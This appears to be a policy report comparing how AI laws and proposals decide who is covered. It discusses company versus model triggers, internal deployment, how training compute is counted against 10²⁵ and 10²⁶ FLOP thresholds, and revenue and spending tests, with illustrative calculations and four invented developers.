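A company rule can also burden harmless work inside a covered firm. A frontier developer may make a transcription tool or a small model that sorts email, and a rule about frontier models would not cover these. If the developer must instead report dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or uses, it has to examine all of them, or at least explain why it didn't. The legislature could keep this burden low by wording the duty sensibly.

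Some duties must attach to a specific model, whatever triggers them. Testers can only test a particular version, with particular tools and safeguards, and their result may mean little for the next version. A rule requiring tests before release must therefore define what counts as a release and how much change requires a new test. Under the scheme of regular reports, the developer must still decide, at least initially, which changes are likely to bring "a substantial capability gain".

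The evasion objection looks weaker. A developer might divide its spending among several legal entities to keep each below the threshold, but courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and they have ways of treating linked companies as one. It would also be fairly obvious, because so few firms train frontier models.

Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to match the trigger for a duty to the aim of the law. They suggested headcount or revenue to protect startups, test results to prevent misuse, and reach to limit large-scale disruption. Test results and reach are known too late to trigger some duties, such as those on handling training data. This is partly why they accept compute as an easily measured first filter, though not as the only test.

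### Mixed designs in California, the EU and a federal blueprint

Theft of secrets, sabotage and models working together are all reasons for the duties to cover the whole company, but a law can still use models to decide which companies have these duties. Any developer that has trained at least one sufficiently large model would then owe duties about everything it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the company itself but think this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

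California's SB 53 comes close to attaching the duty to the company. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million is a large one. A large frontier developer must have a safety framework that covers its internal governance as well as its models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls this framework "enterprise-wide".

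In the statute text from AGORA, the required framework "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", and a catastrophic risk must come from a frontier model. A group of small models, each below the frontier threshold, therefore falls outside the framework even when a covered company runs it. The framework must address ten matters, including the theft of model weights but not the theft of algorithmic secrets.

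California, by contrast, requires a report at the release of each new or "substantially modified" model. It largely leaves companies to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but their frameworks must explain how they make that decision.

The EU's AI Act classes models, not companies, as posing systemic risk, and gives providers duties for each model in that class. Some duties also cover the company more broadly. Under the Code of Practice, a provider that signs up writes a Safety and Security Framework about its general processes, as well as a Model Report on each covered model it places on the market. The Act also regulates uses, such as helping to run critical infrastructure or deciding who gets access to education, so one frontier model can fall under several parts of it. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) sees a weakness in the systemic-risk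 rules' reference to "models", because systems and agents built from models may be replacing them as a significant source of risk.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), borrows from both drug approval and bank supervision. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government teams would test their models, and a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine their safety practices.

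ARI gives a good reason for both testing models and examining the companies that develop them. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger level and the developer did nothing about it. If the developer never ran the tests, examining the company can reveal that.

### Models that never leave the company

What the duty attaches to matters most for models that a developer uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. He also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that in early 2026 leading companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

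An internal model can be riskier than the commercial version of the same model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how developers often give their staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Developers may also let the model write to their code, start training runs or direct other models, a kind of access that no outside customer gets.

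A rule that starts at release misses models used only inside the company that built them, because they are never released in the legal sense. Staff try a model on a few tasks, come to rely on it and give it more permissions, and there is no particular day when it stops being an experiment. The developer might assess the model in January and then retrain it daily on the company's own code, so that by March it is rather different from the model that was assessed, although no single day's change seemed worth reporting. Officials do not hear about such changes from anyone else either, because the model has no customers to complain and no outside researchers to probe it.

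Laws and proposals treat such a model in quite different ways.

| Law or proposal | Does it reach a model used only inside its developer? | What officials learn about internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | A general framework and reports of serious incidents; a Model Report only when the model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Risk summaries, normally every three months; incident reports |
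| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in almost the same words | The same, plus a register of large frontier developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill, 2025) | The duties reach it, but the ban on non-compliant deployment does not | Code, training data and weights, if officials ask |
| ARI blueprint (2026) | Yes, explicitly | Quarterly figures on automated research; notice of major changes within four business days |

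California and New York still require public reports when a developer releases a model, and they add separate duties about internal use. Under both laws, the framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. A developer with fifty engineers using a new model for a month could argue either way.

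The confidential summaries contain the company's conclusions without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that lets officials check them independently. New York's register identifies the developers, but not the models they run in private. Illinois's yearly audits may help there, since the auditor sees unredacted documents.

In the federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, a narrow definition of deployment undercuts a broad definition of developer. The bill covers anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and it would let officials demand the developer's code and weights. But its ban on deploying a non-compliant model applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model in-house for years without complying, and officials would probably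 find out only if an employee told them or the company eventually released the model.

The law is least settled in the EU. If a provider later sells a covered model there, its duties also cover the months of internal use before release. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that the provider never sells. The Act applies to an AI *system* when someone puts it into service, even for the provider's own use, but to a general-purpose *model* only when someone places it on the market. Read literally, the Act excludes a purely internal model.

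Pistillo finds a way round this in recital 97 of the Act's preamble, which treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal models are usually part of such a system, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work.

But the same recital exempts a model that its provider uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, if the use does not affect people's rights. A model that helps to design the next commercial model looks essential to a product, but a company could argue otherwise. The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify. That seems the better reading, but the boundary is untested.

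The users' location adds to the doubt. If engineers in Dublin use the model, the Act plausibly applies. If all the users are in California and nothing they make with the model reaches Europe, it is hard to see how the Act applies. In May 2026, Pistillo still called it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment.

ARI would remove the ambiguity by defining deployment to include internal use, so that the same standards and examinations apply wherever a covered model runs. Developers would also report each quarter on how far AI has automated their own research, including the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that a person checks. This duty attaches to the company because it concerns the developer's research as a whole rather than any one model. In an emergency, the government could halt internal use as well as a release,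 but the order would expire after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

Kwon and Casper suggest two other ways to decide when internal use should count. A law could look at whether the company relies on the system for consequential work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These tests address the danger directly, but officials would have to rely on the company's own answers. Or the duties could begin once the total inference compute a model uses inside the company passes a set limit. A compute limit would be harder to game and would give "extensively" a definite meaning, though a model can use a lot of compute on harmless work.

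To enforce either rule, the state would still need someone to report violations, and employees may be the only reliable source. California protects employees who report such concerns if their jobs involve managing these risks. The RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

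## Setting and counting a training-compute threshold

The EU attaches its heaviest duties to models and California attaches them mostly to companies, but both laws start with training compute, the amount of arithmetic the developer did to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip or group of chips. Training a leading model takes far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, so lawmakers set their thresholds in powers of ten.

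### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute is a rough indicator of a model's ability. Models generally do better when they have more parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up their weights) and train on more text, and both increase the compute used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for using compute, since one figure can replace separate thresholds for model size and data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes using more compute, both to train models and to run them, as "fundamentally what allows AI capabilities to advance".

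Compute is also easier for outsiders to observe than algorithms or datasets, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already keep billing records of which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to hide it.

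But governments have made little use of these traces so far. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Chips that counted their own operations in a tamper-proof way would help, but he cites an estimate that they need up to four years of development and another four to spread widely.

The third reason is that developers can predict a big run's total compute before it starts, because they reserve chips well in advance. The Commission expects a provider to estimate its model's training compute before the main pre-training run and to notify officials within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

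### The thresholds in force

The EU has two thresholds. At 10²³ FLOP, a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model, and its provider owes the basic duties on documentation and copyright. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk.

The lower figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers. Because the preamble to the AI Act associates general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the Commission based the figure on estimates of the training compute of eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An earlier draft used a different value, partly because its examples included academic models trained with less compute, which the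 Commission later dropped as unrepresentative of the market. The model with the most parameters used the least compute because its developer trained it on relatively little text.

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls under the EU's heaviest duties but does not count as a frontier model in any of the three states. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had also used 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers must report to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

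Proposals for international treaties vary even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give figures. The strictest would require licensing or monitoring from 10²² FLOP and ban training above 10²⁴, while two others would allow training up to 10²⁷. Some of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept, but it also suggests that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous.

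### Two ways of counting

A developer can count the operations from the chips or from the model, and the Commission accepts either method.

Counting from the chips means multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve (called utilisation) and the time they run. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is:

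10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

That run's compute almost exactly equals the EU's threshold. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶.

Utilisation is the least reliable part of the estimate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and that share varies with the task. The run above comes to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30 percent utilisation, which is below the EU's threshold, and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50 percent, which is above it.

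*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, reports utilisation measured separately for each stage of training the small model. Utilisation was 85 percent in a stage of continued pre-training and 56 percent in one stage of reinforcement learning. Applied to the large model, the measured values gave a total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30 percent would have given. Both totals are far below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but for a model near the threshold, a difference of this size would decide whether the law applies.

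The other method uses the model's size and the amount of text. For the usual kind of large language model, training compute is roughly:

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from how training works. The model first predicts the next token, which takes about two operations for each parameter. The training software then works out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) rounds this to 4 × 10²⁵.)

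This method requires no guess about utilisation, but it needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The developer of the Thomson models counted only the active parameters.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵ without breaking the rule on accuracy. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method, so officials can spot a convenient assumption. But a provider that estimates it is just below the threshold does not have to send a notification.

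### What goes into the total

Both formulas are easy to apply to a single training run, but modern models go through many stages, and developers also spend compute on work that never becomes part of the model. The Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. (For the 10²³ threshold, only compute that directly updated the model's parameters counts.) The table lists the Commission's main examples.

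| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of earlier models whose weights the developer merged or built on | Training of a larger "parent" model that the new model learned to imitate |
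| | Training of helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that only taught the staff something |

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another, and generating it can take more compute than training on it. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and says that all 100 count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the two models are the same size, each token kept in this example takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on.

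The exemption for public data exists because a developer often cannot tell whether text it finds online came from a model. As worded, it also seems to cover data that the developer generated and published itself. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10²⁴ on generating data and 2 × 10²⁴ on further training. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, and the total falls to 9 × 10²⁴.

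Whether a failed run counts depends on whether anything from it survives in the finished model. If a run crashes after six weeks and the developer restarts it from a saved copy of the weights, the first six weeks count. If the developer abandons the run and starts again from nothing, the compute probably does not count, because it helped only through "lessons learnt by humans". The Commission uses that phrase for exploratory research and failed attempts to generate data, and does not mention abandoned pre-training runs. Leaving such runs out makes sense if the threshold is meant to measure the model, but less sense if it is meant to measure the developer, since a company that has used 10²⁶ FLOP on failed runs has the means to build a very capable model.

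How a threshold counts reinforcement learning matters more each year. After pre-training, the model attempts problems such as math questions or programming tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, many of which score badly. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss these attempts specifically, but the natural reading is that they count, because they improve the model's capabilities and closely resemble discarded synthetic samples, which the guidelines do count. California's statute explicitly includes any reinforcement learning or fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model.

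*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a dispute over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training, or also later improvements and even everyday use. Counting only pre-training would now be a mistake, because a developer could stay below the threshold by shifting effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning. One of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* addresses this by setting a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after pre-training.

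### More models cross the threshold each year

Ansari reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier would be 1/64 of the frontier level three years later. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed the frontier at 10²⁵ FLOP and described 10²⁶ as above it. EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that leading models used around 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of November 2026.

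Two forecasts show how this affects the number of covered models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) gave median estimates of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It estimates that the first was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Both forecasts extend past trends, and in both the number of models added each year keeps growing.

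Counts of existing models are much less reliable. Epoch AI's May 2026 count included about 18 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, three of them above 10²⁶. Another Epoch count, whose date is unclear, included 33 models at or above 10²⁵. When a developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, or the chips and training time, Epoch's staff can apply formulas like those above. Otherwise they estimate compute from the model's benchmark scores. Image and video models lack standard benchmarks, so the staff looked at user preferences and how much compute the company had. The length of a list can therefore depend on how much guesswork its compilers accept.

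The three models known to be above 10²⁶ in May 2026 are also far fewer than the 30 that Epoch projected for January 2027. Developers have probably stopped publishing the details that outsiders need to estimate training compute, since all three known models date from 2025, but growth may have slowed instead. Governments that receive notifications may have better numbers than the public.

Many of the new models will come from companies that the law already covers. A fixed threshold therefore most affects second-tier developers, which reach 10²⁵ FLOP a few years after the leaders and with much smaller budgets.

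France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold in 2025 to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and it made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. One proposal, which Ansari attributes to Erben and colleagues, is to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, in line with the American states, and review it periodically.

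### More ability arrives below it

Raising the threshold solves only half of the problem, because models below it are also getting better. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports thresholds but acknowledges that better training methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

Prices give some idea of the speed. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on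 the level of performance, and another that found a 24.5-fold yearly decline on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on a second.

These figures measure the cost of using a model, whereas the thresholds measure the compute used to train it. Faster chips, better software and competition between sellers can all lower the price of an answer without changing how the developer trained the model. The spread in the figures also means a legislature could not simply lower its threshold by a standard factor every year.

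Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card provide more direct evidence. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best freely downloadable models of this size trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures of ability, such as science questions and user ratings. Developers can train a small model with far less compute than a frontier model needs, especially if it learns by imitating a larger model, whose training the Commission does not count. A small model that matches last year's frontier on general benchmarks may still be worse at long, complicated tasks that favour larger models, such as planning an attack on a power grid, but nobody should assume that it is.

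As an illustration, suppose a model must initially be trained with at least 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to give expert help with a pathogen, and the compute needed for that ability falls threefold each year. After one year, a developer could build such a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly the state laws' threshold. After three years, it would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would have no obligations under those laws.

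Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time therefore depends on its purpose. If a law is meant for monitoring the newest and least understood models, its threshold needs to rise with the frontier. The EU's law partly has this purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will change as capabilities increase. The threshold needs to fall if the purpose is to prevent a particular harm, such as the death of more than 50 people, because the capability needed to cause the harm stays roughly the same while the compute needed to reach that capability shrinks. The American state laws define catastrophic risk in this absolute way, but their threshold of 10²⁶ was chosen when that figure was at or above the frontier.

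### Compute spent after training

Developers can also get better results from a model by letting it use more compute when it answers. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, produce many answers and pick the best, or work for hours as an agent, using tools and checking its own results. A threshold that counts only training compute leaves out this inference compute.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU's threshold, Biden's order nor Britain's voluntary code dealt with inference. It suggests that an ability that would require 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. The hundredfold gap is illustrative rather than measured, and the true figure must vary by task. Repeated attempts help a great deal when the model can check its own answer, for example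 by running a program to see if it crashes, but much less when checking requires a laboratory.

The gap is becoming more important. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity in general grew 2.6 times.

Adding inference compute to the thresholds is hard. Training happens once, before release, and the developer controls it, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, in amounts that users largely decide. A total across all users would mostly measure popularity, so a basic chatbot with a hundred million users could score higher than a dangerous model with fifty users. A limit on each task would be closer to the risk, but the law would then cover some uses of a model and not others, and the developer could not know in advance whether it was covered.

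Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also run it for as long as they like, and no company can count the compute they use. When a company runs the model, tracking each customer's compute use raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but he considered none of the twenty adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

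The best-defined case is a model used only inside the company that developed it, because that company controls all of the use. The total that Kwon and Casper suggest as a trigger for duties on internal deployment would work there. For released models, it is more practical for testers to give a model plenty of time and tools before judging what it can do, so that the test results, rather than the threshold, account for extra inference compute.

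### The 2026 dispute over 10²⁵ in Washington

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Anthropic said that the draft reflected the *Advanced AI Framework* it had published in June, which proposed covering developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also meet a test based on AI revenue or research spending (Anthropic, 2026).

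David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold in an October 17 post, asking, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He raised the issue again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had renewed his call for federal legislation. EconoTimes puts the gap between the proposed threshold and the leading models at about a hundredfold. Sacks argued that small firms would find the costs harder to bear than the established laboratories would.

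Sacks is right that 10²⁵ no longer marks the frontier, but the bill would not necessarily cover most startups. Under the June framework, a company that trains a large model but has modest revenue and spending has no obligations. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, Chen Yuli counted only five companies that would meet both the compute and money tests today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Sacks's argument is stronger when he says "eventually", because as training gets cheaper, almost every serious AI company will pass 10²⁵ FLOP and the compute threshold will exclude almost none of them. The money test alone would then determine who is covered.

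A threshold far below the frontier could also be deliberate. Anthropic's framework says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It also proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. On this view, the distance from the frontier matters less than what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can now do, and compute alone is not enough to determine that.

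Safety advocates criticized the same draft from the other side, mostly because it limited the government's power to block a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a crude measure. They argue, as Heim and Koessler did in 2024 and many later papers have since, that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve a closer look. Officials would then use better evidence, such as test results, to decide what the developer must do. Bommasani and colleagues took much the same position, and Ansari also considers training thresholds useful for screening but inadequate on their own.

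This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, provided that a closer look actually follows and the duties before it are light. Similarly, a false alarm in medical screening is tolerable if it leads only to a second test.

Current laws do not quite follow this design. In the EU, a provider can argue that its model should not count as posing systemic risk, but the full duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The three American states do not reassess a model that crosses 10²⁶ FLOP, so its developer must publish reports on it even if every test shows that it is harmless. Whether the heavier duties also apply depends on the company's revenue, not on evidence about the model.

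The filter argument is much weaker for the models that a threshold misses, because they get no second test. Like any legislature that covers only the leading developers, defenders of a threshold still have to bet that new dangers will appear first in those developers' models. That bet has been reasonable so far. If small models trail the frontier by up to a year, as Epoch found, officials who watch the largest models could get several months' warning of what smaller ones will be able to do.

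But the warning period could shrink if developers put more of their compute into inference, or if a specialised model became dangerous in one field without being highly capable in others. A small company's virology model, for example, might never have a larger predecessor for officials to learn from.

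## Using company size, and combining it with compute

A compute threshold is based only on the model, so American legislators have added a second test based on the developer's finances. California sets its threshold at $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year, and frontier developers below it have only the lighter duties. Other bills and proposals use spending, either alone or combined with revenue, and their thresholds range from $50 million to $10 billion.

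### What a company's size stands for

Company size is mostly a stand-in for the ability to pay the fixed costs of compliance. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) explains the two tiers of California's law this way, with stricter duties for "better-resourced" developers and a basic set for the rest. Size also roughly indicates a developer's importance in the market. If a developer selling billions of dollars' worth of AI services had its model fail or be taken over by an attacker, many hospitals, banks and offices would be in trouble.

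A developer's size has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible is equally dangerous whether its developer earned $5 million or $5 billion last year. Size and danger are somewhat correlated because very capable models have usually been expensive to train. But that connects danger to a company's spending, and its revenue mostly reflects how well it marketed last year's models.

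### Revenue, spending and headcount

Revenue is the easiest figure to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. The legislature also has no new terms to define. But revenue includes everything a company sells, and it lags behind the company's growth. If a developer launches its first product in January 2027 and earns $3 billion by December, California will count it as a large frontier developer only from January 2028. Revenue also understates the importance of a company that gives its models away, since thousands of businesses may run a model from downloaded weights without paying its developer.

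Spending on training follows the size of the models more closely, but the law must say what counts as spending. Cloud companies often invest in AI start-ups partly by giving them free use of chips, and a rule that counts only money spent could miss that support. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided the problem by pricing a training run at average market rates for cloud computing.

Research spending is broader still, since it adds salaries, experiments and failed runs. That makes it a better sign of what a company could build next, but a company that also makes phones and a search engine has to decide which engineers' pay to include. Companies also normally spread the price of their own chips over several years but record the cost of rented chips at once, so two laboratories doing identical work can report different sums. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced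 in July, deals with this by counting amounts "paid or incurred" however the company books them. Its definition includes spending on security and evaluation, so, oddly, a developer reaches the threshold sooner if it spends more on safety.

The EU's cybersecurity rules use headcount as one measure of company size, but it works poorly for AI because a few hundred people with enough chips can train a frontier model. None of the American bills discussed here uses headcount.

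### How the money lines moved

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the cost condition because critics expected computing to become so cheap that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would soon cover far more than frontier models.

The effect of the $100 million cost condition depends on the price of chips. The chips in the earlier example can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent utilisation, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million, and the condition excludes nobody who crosses the compute threshold. If the rent falls to $1, the same run costs about $70 million and the developer is exempt. A cost condition therefore does nothing at first, then gradually exempts developers as training gets cheaper,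 regardless of what their models can do.

California's next bill, SB 53, based its threshold on the company's revenue instead of the model's cost. Amendments in September 2025 raised that threshold from $100 million to $500 million, days before the committee's final hearing. The committee lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, and its analysis does not connect either figure to risk. The same amendments added the lower tier, so a company with $200 million in revenue would face only the lighter duties.

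New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* pointed out that this could cover a different group of companies from California's revenue test. The final version of the act uses revenue, as California does.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it set a $50 million revenue floor for every frontier developer, which no state law does. A company below the floor would have had no obligations under the frontier rules, whatever models it had trained. The draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million, as California does, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft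 Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* notes that both figures included affiliates' revenue.

About seven weeks later, the same two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which dropped the floor for ordinary frontier developers and based its upper tiers on both revenue and spending. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

| Law or proposal | Money test | Combined with 10²⁶ FLOP? |
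|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over $100 million to train the model | Yes |
| SB 53 (2025) | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Yes, for the heavier duties |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Over $50 million revenue for any duties; over $500 million for the heavier ones | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), large developers | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, both over 36 months | Yes |
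| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, both over 36 months | Yes |
| ARI blueprint (August 2026) | At least $100 million on training in the past year | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) | Over $1 billion of AI research spending in the past year, or planned for the current one | No |

The measurement period matters as much as the dollar threshold. A billion dollars over 36 months averages $333 million a year, a third of the annual amount Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Fifty million dollars of revenue over 36 months averages less than $17 million a year, so the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition excludes only companies with very little revenue. The bill repeats the calculation on the first day of each month, so the heavier duties could apply to a fast-growing company before the next calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's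 test is the most forward-looking because it counts planned spending.

### Four invented developers

Four hypothetical companies illustrate the differences. Aster is a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing. Birch is an established AI vendor. Cobalt is a very large technology firm that trains several mid-sized general-purpose models for its own products. Dune is a small laboratory owned by a carmaker.

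| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on training | Yearly spending on AI research, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 3 × 10²⁶ | $10 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| Birch | 10²⁷ | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Cobalt | 4 × 10²⁵ | $80 billion | $150 million | $1.1 billion |
| Dune | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $5 million (its parent earns $60 billion) | $220 million | $400 million |

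The next table applies four rules, with lines taken from the laws and proposals above.

| Rule | Aster | Birch | Cobalt | Dune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone (over 10²⁶ FLOP) | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Compute AND revenue (over $500 million) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered, through its parent |
| Compute AND training spending (at least $100 million) | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
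| Research spending alone (over $1 billion) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Only Birch is covered every time, and it is the company that nobody would argue about.

The most worrying result is that Aster escapes the compute-and-revenue rule. Its largest run used twice as much compute as Dune's, and it spends $1.2 billion a year, yet in California it would not have to publish a safety framework or assess its models for catastrophic risk. It would still have to publish a short report giving its website and contact details and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but none of these items concerns danger. The report is due only when the company releases a model. If Aster uses its models only internally, as a start-up without a product may well do, it would publish nothing. It also would not have to send the state regular confidential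 summaries of risks from internal use, so officials would receive almost nothing except incident reports.

Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, Aster would not have owed even those obligations, since its revenue is below $50 million. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier but not the tier for large developers, because its revenue over 36 months is $30 million, even though it spent $3.6 billion in the same period. The revenue condition in that tier makes little sense for a company like this, because meeting the spending condition already shows that it can pay.

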